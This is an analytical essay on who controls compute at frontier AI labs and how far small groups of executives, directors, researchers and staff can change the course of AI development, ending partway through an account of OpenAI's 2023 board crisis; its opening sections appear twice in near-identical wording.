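# How much a small group of frontier AI developers can change the course of AI, and who decides on compute

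## What it would mean for a small group to change the course of AI

A frontier AI developer, often called a lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They all depend on compute, the computing power needed to train and run these models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A few hundred to a few thousand people work close to the decisions on how much compute these companies buy and how they use it. Some are executives and board members, and others are researchers and engineers who design the models, keep the machines running and test the models before customers see them.

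Employees have tried to change their companies' course since at least 2018, when Google staff campaigned against a Pentagon contract. Since 2023 they have tried more often, with petitions, threats to resign, public criticism and a union vote. Observers disagree about how much a small group of employees can achieve. That depends largely on which decision they want to influence, and most of the important decisions concern how a company allocates and uses its compute.

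### From buying chips to releasing a model

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use part of their parent companies' much larger fleets. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that labs often have to pay for capacity before they know how many customers they will have. A lab that buys too much loses its profit margin, and one that buys too little has to ration its service, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026.

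The lab then divides its compute between inference, which means running finished models for customers, and research and development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

A training run is one continuous use of compute to produce or improve a model. Before it starts, researchers settle the model's general design, choose the data and decide how many times the model will go through it. For a language model, the first stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The next stage is post-training, which Epoch AI describes as a set of further techniques that can improve a model's reasoning or stop it from answering malicious requests. One of these techniques is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for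 good answers.

The final training run that produces a released model takes a smaller share of a lab's research compute spending than one might expect. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data, tests of ideas and models that the companies never released. The sample is only three companies, and the error bars are wide. But if the pattern holds, a lab that cancelled its next final run and changed nothing else would keep at least three quarters of its research compute spending, so anyone who demands that a lab "stop training" has to specify which work should stop.

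After the last training stage, the company tests the model, decides who may use it and on what terms, and runs many copies of it at once.

### Why compute is a point of control

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but compute is easier to control than any of these. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to four properties. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because an owner can deny someone access to chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. It is quantifiable, because chips and the operations they perform can be counted. Finally, its production is concentrated, with a few firms dominating several key steps in making the chips. Whoever controls compute can therefore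 see who is building what, steer resources towards some projects and away from others, and enforce bans on particular training runs.

Sastry and colleagues wrote mainly with governments in mind, but they count decision-makers at AI companies among their "policymakers", and their reasoning also applies within a firm. A manager can stall a project by refusing the chips needed to test an idea, even though the manager cannot make the researcher forget it. Compute could also matter beyond a single firm. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and a possible lever in any joint slowdown.

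Controlling compute has become a weaker way to steer AI. In 2023 a US executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that no publicly known model had passed by early 2024. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less compute than that. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute, since developers with small, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models. The worry seems sound to me, but it applies more to outsiders who would police many developers than to staff who want to redirect one.

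## What it would mean for a small group to change the course of AI

A frontier AI developer, often called a lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. All of them depend on compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) needed to train and run these models. A few hundred to a few thousand people work close to the decisions about how much compute these companies buy and how they use it. Some are executives and board members, and others are researchers and engineers who design the models, keep the machines running and test the results before customers see them.

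Employees have tried to change their companies' course since at least 2018, when Google staff campaigned against a Pentagon contract. More recent attempts have included petitions, threats to resign, public criticism and a union vote. Observers disagree about how much a small group can achieve. That depends largely on which decision the group wants to change, and many of the important decisions concern how a company allocates and uses its compute.

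### From buying chips to releasing a model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use part of the much larger fleets of chips that their parent companies own. Labs often have to pay for capacity before they know how much demand they will have, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A lab that buys too much erodes its profit margin, and one that buys too little has to ration its service, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026.

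The lab then divides its compute between inference, which means running finished models for customers, and research and development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

A training run is one continuous use of compute to produce or improve a model. Before it starts, researchers settle the model's general design, choose the data and decide how many times to train on it. A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. It then goes through post-training, which Epoch AI describes as a set of further techniques that can improve a model's reasoning or stop it from answering malicious requests. One of these is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

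Final training runs, which produce the models that labs release, appear to take up a minority of research compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to other work, such as experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models that were never released. The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but if the pattern holds, a lab that cancelled its next final run and changed nothing else would keep at least three quarters of its research compute spending, so a demand that a lab "stop training" has to specify which work should stop.

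Before release the company tests the model and decides who may use it and on what terms. It then runs many copies at once.

### Why compute is a point of control

Development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but compute is easier to control than any of these. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to four properties. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because an owner can deny someone a chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. It is quantifiable, because chips and the operations they perform can be counted. And a small number of firms dominate several key steps in making the chips. Whoever controls compute can therefore see who is building what, steer resources towards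 some projects over others, and enforce bans on training runs.

Sastry and colleagues count decision-makers at AI companies among their "policymakers", and their reasoning about compute also applies within a firm. A manager can stall a project by refusing the chips needed to test an idea, even though the manager cannot make a researcher forget it.

The weaknesses of compute as a control point have grown. In 2023 a US executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had crossed that threshold by early 2024. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had stayed below it. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute, because clusters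 too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss instead, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Labs would adopt common limits based partly on loss, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that loss does not capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning. If progress comes more from efficiency and less from the quantity of chips, the people who find the efficiencies gain influence relative to those who approve chip purchases, at least while people rather than AI systems find them.

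### Short-term agency

Short-term agency is the ability to change, within months or a few years, what AI is built, how fast or under what conditions. A chief executive may have it through authority, and a scientist through persuasion. Staff without authority can also use leverage, which is the ability to change an employer's decision by harming its interests or threatening to. A group can have a lot of agency over one matter and almost none over another, so it helps to consider each one separately.

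The largest change a small group could make is to the pace of development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Training and technical progress would continue. A company can do some of this alone, as Anthropic did when it committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Shared limits on the rate of progress require other companies to join, and some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal.

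A small group could also change the split between safety and product work, where small changes are easier to make and to measure. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. The company called the figure conservative because it put work that advanced safety and capability equally in the capability category. The percentage is therefore open to argument, since it depends on how such work is classified.

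Conditions of release cover the tests a model must pass, the safeguards it ships with and whether the company will hold it back if something looks wrong. Decisions about military use are largely about whether to sign a contract and which prohibitions to include in it. Company positions on law are the hardest of these to see from outside because lobbying often happens in private, though some executives publish their views. For example, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation.

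Declining one contract costs a company the revenue from that contract, while slowing down puts at risk what investors are paying for. The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a similar distinction in the May 2026 essay *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. Lovely credits AI workers with a lot of influence over whether their bosses sign with the Pentagon, but does not expect them to turn their employers away from building AI that replaces human labour.

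### Who holds the power

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by Roy Bahat, argues that technical staff may have more say over AI than the chief executives who get most of the attention. An accomplished technologist once told Bahat, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but the necessary training takes years, so a lab that loses its researchers cannot quickly replace them. Such a loss could be fatal to the lab, though it would not be to an ordinary software company.

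Bahat also argues that staff hear more criticism than their leaders do, have less pride at stake in changing their minds and feel less need to maximise the share price regardless of the consequences. They understand the technology and can act faster than a legislature. Bahat wants them to organise, perhaps through an elected representative on the company's board or through a works council, a formal body that lets employees advise management.

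Belfield (2020) made the scarcity argument before the present boom, reasoning in *Activism by the AI Community* that organisations which depend on highly skilled workers are less able to withstand a failure to reach a deal with them. Bahat's evidence for the stronger claim, that staff outrank executives, consists of conversations and a list of episodes. The list shows that lab employees speak up unusually often, but it is weaker evidence that they get what they ask for. Bahat also cites pay packages of $5 million or more a year as a sign of power. This is hard to reconcile with the point about share prices, because where much of that pay is company stock, it ties the employee to the company's valuation.

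Bahat disagrees with people who hold that executives and investors decide, but accepts their main premise. Training a single model can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and "ultimately, the leaders of these companies control those budgets." The disagreement is over how much weight this fact deserves. The largest labs plan data centres that cost far more than the labs earn, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out, so they must keep outside investors willing to fund them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money". Lovely expects Google's executives to do whatever they think will maximise shareholder value, because executives who do otherwise eventually lose their jobs.

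DeepMind's history supports this view. When Google bought the company in 2014, its founders secured a promise of an independent ethics board, which met once, in 2015. According to Lovely, the founders tried to break away in 2017, but Google raised their and their staff's pay and stock awards, and they stayed. These researchers were about as scarce as any in the world, but their scarcity got them more money, not independence. Executives and investors are separate actors, however. Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute, and a chief executive with many willing backers does not have to obey any one of them.

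On another view, it hardly matters who decides, because competition determines the decision. A lab that slows down loses customers, then revenue, then the money to buy compute, and a rival builds the same system a few months later. Epoch AI observes that frontier models keep only a small lead over open models that run on a personal computer, so a company that stopped improving its models would struggle to keep its market advantage. Denain and Wu give a reason followers can catch up: most research spending goes on finding out what works, and a competitor who learns what works can skip much of that research. The extreme form of this view is determinism, the belief that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed which technologies arrive and in what order.

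Amodei holds a moderate version of determinism, arguing that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and that coordination would let companies slow down without giving up commercial advantage. But Amodei also writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, which a strict determinist would have to deny. Karpf agrees that there is a race but denies that it is inevitable, because regulation changes what the market rewards. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Lovely disputes the objection that a rival will take the work one company refuses, arguing that the rival's staff have leverage too and that a refusal at one company sets an example for the next.

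### Five questions for every case

These views lead to different expectations. If Bahat is right, employers should give way when enough scarce staff credibly threaten to leave, even on matters close to the business. If executives and investors decide, staff should win mainly where the concession is cheap or where management already leaned their way. If competition rules, a company may well give way, but it should either reverse itself later or watch a competitor do what it declined to do. Five questions help to tell these apart in any given episode:

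1. What did the staff demand?
2. What would refusal have cost the employer?
3. Which decision changed?
4. Did the change last?
5. Would it have happened anyway?

How much refusing the group would hurt a company depends on how many people would actually leave, what they could get elsewhere and how soon the company could replace them. A promise or a new committee, such as the ethics board that met once, is weak evidence that the group changed the company's decision. It is much stronger evidence if the company leaves a contract unsigned, halts a training run or moves chips from one team to another.

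The last two questions draw on *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022), which describes a method for valuing features of the world's history. The value of a state of affairs is its significance (average value per unit of time) multiplied by its persistence (how long it lasts). Contingency is the extent to which that value depends on a particular decision. Suppose staff persuade a lab to pause a training run for eight weeks, and late chip deliveries would have delayed it for six of those weeks anyway. The pause persists for eight weeks, but only two of those weeks result from the staff's efforts.

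Google's 2018 dispute shows how the answers can differ. Employees demanded that the company withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Refusing would have risked Google's standing with engineers whom other employers also wanted, a point that *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) stresses. Google did not renew the contract in 2019, most likely because of the staff campaign. But by May 2026 Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful use", and the Maven work had long since gone to Palantir, as Lovely recounts. The staff changed what Google did for some years but did not stop the Pentagon from getting its system.

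## How many people decide where computing power goes

Directors and chief executives commit the money for compute, a few managers divide the chips among projects, and researchers use them to train models. Public companies have to name their directors and largest shareholders, so the people who commit the money are fairly easy to list. The managers and researchers are much harder to count, and some of the best-known figures come from a single remark.

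### The people who commit the money

Hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres, own most of the world's AI chips. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Some of this money goes to things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and most of the growth is in data centres.

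The plans also change quickly. In July Google raised its planned spending by $15 billion, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), a fund manager's commentary. That increase was larger than Anthropic's total compute spending in the third quarter, which Josh You puts at nearly $10 billion in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

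In companies like these, the chief executive and the finance chief draw up the spending plan, and the board approves it. Shareholders elect directors but do not vote on data centres. At Meta and Alphabet, founders hold most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg had roughly 60% of the votes at Meta in 2025, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half at Alphabet. No shareholder has a majority of the votes at Amazon or Microsoft.

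Investors can still push down a company's share price when it spends heavily. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia* that Google lost about half a trillion dollars of market value in October 2026 because its spending was using up its free cash flow (the cash left over after investment), while the market rewarded Microsoft for more restraint. The next day, Amazon reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion and left its 2026 plan unchanged, although it has no founder who can outvote all other shareholders. Management can apparently ignore the market for a quarter, but this is a weak test because only two months of the year remained and Amazon must have already committed most of the money. The plans for 2027 will be a better test.

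### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders control most of its shareholder votes through a single share. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, this share goes to a company that the co-founders own together, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters but no claim on profits. The co-founders are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can decide how to vote the share (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026).

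The arrangement separates control from wealth almost completely. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*). The co-founders could give away 98% of their stock and keep the controlling vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If no majority of them agrees, the share carrying that vote is split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Amazon and Google, which are major investors in Anthropic and supply it with compute, hold non-voting shares.

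However, the right to pick most of the board belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than the co-founders. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. In October 2026 the trust had one empty seat and four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. On paper, these four outsiders can replace most of the people who oversee Anthropic's chief executive.

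Anthropic's staff, apart from the co-founders, will hold a special class of share that votes only on a few matters. According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That gives staff a formal role, which most workers lack, in disputes between the founders and the trustees, but no vote on training runs or chip orders.

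OpenAI has a different structure. Its reorganisation in October 2025 gave its nonprofit foundation the right to appoint the company's directors, though largely the same people sat on both boards. The Information's chart of the company's leadership from November 2025 lists eight directors, of whom only Sam Altman, the chief executive, works there full time. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) points out that big technology companies own large but not controlling stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's eight directors therefore have the authority to stop a deal, but they may not use it. In *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, a podcast interview from The Verge in the summer of 2026, one well-informed reporter, Hayden Field, describes Altman as surrounded by board members who will support him.

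The five largest hyperscalers (the four above and Oracle), OpenAI and Anthropic each have a board of roughly seven to fifteen people. Adding the finance chiefs and Anthropic's trustees gives 70 to 100 people with some formal say over spending. Perhaps 20 to 30 of them could settle a spending decision even if the others objected. The estimate of 70 to 100 is fairly reliable, but the estimate of 20 to 30 depends on guesses about who defers to whom.

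### Contracts that outlast a decision

Much of the spending is already committed, so whoever runs these companies next year won't be able to change it. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic has signed seven large compute contracts worth $630 billion in total, of which 70% is non-cancellable. It owes about $441 billion whether or not it uses the chips, more than three times the $122 billion it held in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion.

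By November 2025, OpenAI's commitments were even larger. Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, reports commitments of about $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts of capacity, while OpenAI's revenue was reportedly about $13 billion a year. It is unclear how much of these commitments OpenAI could cancel.

These contracts make it hard for anyone inside a lab to reduce how much compute it buys. They are less of an obstacle to changing what the chips are used for. If Anthropic stopped a training run tomorrow, it would save very little money, but it could use the same chips to serve customers. A lab that is short of capacity would earn some revenue from the switch. The main drawback of a pause would be a delay to the next model, and how much that matters depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

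### Who divides compute inside a lab

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, described in a 2025 interview how the company divides its chips. Top executives split them between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research divide the research share among projects, and a small team moves chips between projects.

Jakub Pachocki is still chief scientist, but the group above has changed a great deal. At least seven senior people left between April and the summer of 2026, including Fidji Simo, who had run OpenAI's applications business. Brockman took over much of their work and, according to The Verge, now runs consumer and enterprise products, core infrastructure and the Scaling group, which obtains the computing power to train and run OpenAI's models and works to use it efficiently. He is therefore responsible for both the products that compete with research for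 chips and the infrastructure that supplies both. Altman concentrates on research and long-term direction, according to Field, so he, Brockman and a handful of colleagues probably still decide the main split of computing power between research and products.

The division causes constant friction. According to Field, researchers complain that they get too little, while the product side says it needs everything. OpenAI reassesses the allocation every quarter, according to a Fortune (2024) investigation into why the company's safety team had received far less than the 20% of compute it was promised. Executives sometimes change the allocation sooner. In March 2025, OpenAI took a large amount of compute from research to keep an image generator running when demand for it was huge. Brockman, quoted by Gizmodo, called this "sacrificing the future for the present."

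This is good evidence that a very small group can redirect a frontier lab within weeks. The change needed no new chips, new contract or shareholder vote. But the executives moved compute towards paying customers, which they were already under commercial pressure to do. Moving it from a popular product to safety research would be a harder test of their independence.

At OpenAI, probably ten to twenty people decide where computing power goes, counting the executives, the two research leaders and the team that reassigns chips. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI work in a similar way, the total for the main American labs is 50 to 100. This estimate is weak because it extends one executive's account of OpenAI to four other companies. Google in particular is likely to differ. Its chips serve Google DeepMind, other parts of Google and outside cloud customers, as Epoch AI points out, so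 someone above the lab has to divide them before the lab's own managers can.

Organisation charts are a limited guide to who decides where computing power goes. The Information shows "more than 30 people with power at OpenAI," which is a useful upper limit for its senior leadership. But the same page describes Brockman as spending most of the time writing code. In the same month, Goldman profiled Brockman as the leader of the most expensive infrastructure project in the history of the technology industry. Both descriptions may have been accurate, but a reader of the chart alone would have missed Brockman's infrastructure role, which was the more important of the two.

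### Who can run frontier training

Control over chips matters little without people who know how to use them. Bahat's figure of about 100 people comes from a single technologist. Naveen Rao, an AI entrepreneur, puts the number at "only a couple hundred people in the world." He is quoted in *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?*, an opinion essay in The Blaze by the engineer Stephen Pimentel.

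Neither figure comes with a list of names or a definition, and "able to train a frontier model" could mean several things. Very few people could direct the whole process, from the choice of data to reinforcement learning. Many more could run one part of it well, and a lab needs all the parts. An estimate of 100 or 200 may be about right for the people who could design the next model. The number whose absence would delay a training run could easily be several times larger, because it would include little-known engineers who keep thousands of chips working together.

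Some of the knowledge also belongs to teams. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws on off-the-record conversations with lab leaders, describes managing "yolo runs" as a coveted skill. In these large training runs, a team changes many things at once without first testing each one separately. The labs that do this well have skilled technical leads and a culture in which ideas come from the bottom up. On this view, a rival that hired five top researchers from another lab would get less than it paid for, and the lab that lost them might cope better than expected.

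Meta's experience fits this account. According to The Blaze's essay, 11 of the 14 people who wrote the paper on Meta's first LLaMA model had left by 2025, and several of them moved to the French company Mistral. Meta still had some of the largest chip orders in the world, but Interconnects judged from the gaps between Meta's releases that the company was still looking for a way to make full use of its talent and resources. The departures, reorganisations and a change of strategy happened at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the trouble came from losing those 11 people.

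Pimentel also cites DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that matched leading American systems in early 2025 with about a tenth of the computing power, as proof that talent can matter more than money. The example supports that point, but it undermines the idea that only a couple of hundred people can do the work, because few people in Silicon Valley would have counted DeepSeek's engineers among them in 2023. Know-how spreads through papers, conference gossip and job changes, so estimates based on who is well known in San Francisco tend to be too low.

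The best available staff count is OpenAI's, which was more than 3,000 in November 2025. Even if all of Rao's couple of hundred people worked there, they would be less than a fifteenth of its staff. A petition signed by a tenth of OpenAI's staff could therefore include nearly all or none of the people who are hard to replace.

### Who owns the chips

Ownership of compute is highly concentrated, though less so among the labs themselves than many people assume. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone held around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

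OpenAI and Anthropic rented their computing power. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If one group controlled every frontier lab, more than half of the world's AI chips would therefore probably still be outside its control. Most of those chips were doing other work, and they were spread across many places, so a newcomer could not easily have combined them for a frontier training run, but someone outside the group could still have rented some of them.

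The ownership figures are estimates, but they are fairly well founded. Nvidia, the dominant chip maker, has disclosed that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' figures to divide that half among the hyperscalers, then checks the result against the companies' capital spending. Two of its releases give the hyperscalers' share at the start of 2024 as about 60% and 63%, so an error of a few percentage points would not be surprising.

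A bigger problem is that these figures are from the end of 2025. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If that growth continued through 2026, the chips counted in these figures now make up only about 30% of the total. If the five hyperscalers bought 60% of the chips added since then, their share would have fallen from 71% to about 63% in one year.

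Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028. *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the reasoning. The world would add 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, and the two labs would account for half of the additions by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so half of the new capacity would do far more work than everything built before it.

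This argument has a gap. Other companies would get the remaining half of the new chips, which are just as efficient. Getting half of the new capacity would bring the two labs close to half of the total, but they would pass that mark only if their share of new capacity kept rising in 2028. Even so, the argument seems right about the direction, and that shift would give the few dozen people who run the two companies control of far more of the world's compute. They would rent much of it, though, so its owners would also have some power over it.

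### Who can block compute from outside

Nvidia and its competitors can decide whom to supply first, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, as Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* describes. But a company that earns half of its data-centre revenue from four or five customers also has to keep most of them satisfied. Google is the least exposed to suppliers' decisions, since chips it designs itself provide about three quarters of its compute.

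Cloud providers have more direct power over the labs that rent from them, and Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI models. Long contracts limit what a provider can do to a lab in the short term, but the provider could still decline to supply more computing power, and at current growth rates a lab that cannot expand falls behind within a year. Tully reports that Anthropic has started to buy some of its own chips and install them in data centres that others operate. This will reduce its dependence on cloud providers but not end it.

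Lenders and investors matter most where a company has committed to spend far more than it earns. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. That covers less than a tenth of its $1.4 trillion in commitments. Goldman writes that in 2025 Nvidia reportedly discussed guaranteeing loans for OpenAI's data centres. This would make Nvidia a supplier to OpenAI, a shareholder in it and a guarantor of its debt. If Nvidia withdrew, OpenAI would have to find new sources of chips and credit at the same time.

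Governments can refuse export licences, building permits and grid connections. They can also stop a finished model. In June 2026 the US government abruptly shut down Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Mike Krieger, head of Anthropic's Labs team, told Big Technology's conference that month that it was unclear why the government had singled Fable out. About 150 security experts signed a letter against the restrictions. Anthropic was later able to offer Fable again, but for a time a few officials had more control over it than the people who built it. The US government is well placed to do this because so much AI hardware is in the United States. GSFM puts the US share of global AI compute capacity at 93%. That figure looks high and GSFM gives no method for it, but nobody disputes that the United States has most of the capacity.

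Local opposition works more slowly. Data centres need land, power and the consent of nearby communities, and Goldman describes the centres as flash points in local elections. A county that rejects a site can delay a company by months, but it will not stop a company with plans in five states.

The table lists these groups in rough order of size. "Decide" means a group can choose where compute goes and have others carry out the choice. "Obstruct" means it can delay or prevent a choice someone else has made. The numbers overlap because a chief executive can also be a director and a founder.

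| Group | Rough number | Authority to decide | Ability to obstruct | Quality of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, finance chiefs and controlling founders at the five hyperscalers, OpenAI and Anthropic | 20–30 | Very high, within existing contracts | Very high | Fair: the names are public, but their real influence is partly guesswork |
| All directors, finance chiefs and trustees of the same companies | 70–100 | High on paper, seldom used against management | High: they can refuse a deal or remove a chief executive | Good |
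| Managers and small teams who divide compute inside the main American labs | 50–100 | High over the use of chips, little over how many the lab buys | High for a single project | Weak: extended from one account of OpenAI |
| Researchers who could direct frontier training | 100 to a few hundred | Some, over methods and experiments | High if many leave together | Weak: remarks by people in the industry |
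| Senior people at chip makers, lenders and government agencies | Probably hundreds | None over a lab's internal priorities | High, especially for governments | Guess |
| All employees of the main American labs | Perhaps 10,000 or more | Almost none | Moderate if they act together, low alone | Weak: only OpenAI's figure has a source here |
| Workers who make the chips and build, power and run the data centres, and local officials who approve the sites | Tens of thousands at least | None | Local and slow, except at a few critical suppliers | Guess |

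## The 2023 removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, using a power that boards seldom use. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit. By the following Tuesday, Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

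In the first accounts, the staff more or less overruled the board. Evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that Microsoft and Altman's circle played a larger part than those accounts described. Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. By then, most of the people involved in the firing had testified about it under oath.

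### What the board controlled

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money, and left the nonprofit's board in charge of it. Investors could not vote the directors out. They also had to accept that OpenAI's founding charter "always comes first", even if this cost them their whole stake (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*).

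Even Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion, had no seat on the board. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for certain major decisions, including any merger, dissolution or change of structure, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case. The examples did not include choosing the chief executive. The directors were therefore able to fire Altman without asking anyone.

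They had much less control over the computers, because OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the company could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI. GeekWire reported from the trial that Microsoft had instead diverted scarce compute from its own AI teams. If OpenAI's researchers moved to Microsoft, they would be joining the company that already owned the computers they used.

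### The case against Altman

Four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman. They were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his board seat the same day. In public the directors gave no example and said only that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with them and that they had lost confidence in him, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press.

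Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified about it in October 2025, and LessWrong has long extracts from the testimony under the title *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it seemed feasible only after several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

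Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the deployment safety board, an internal body, to review a new model. When she checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, his account did not match Altman's, and she sent the model through the review to be safe (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

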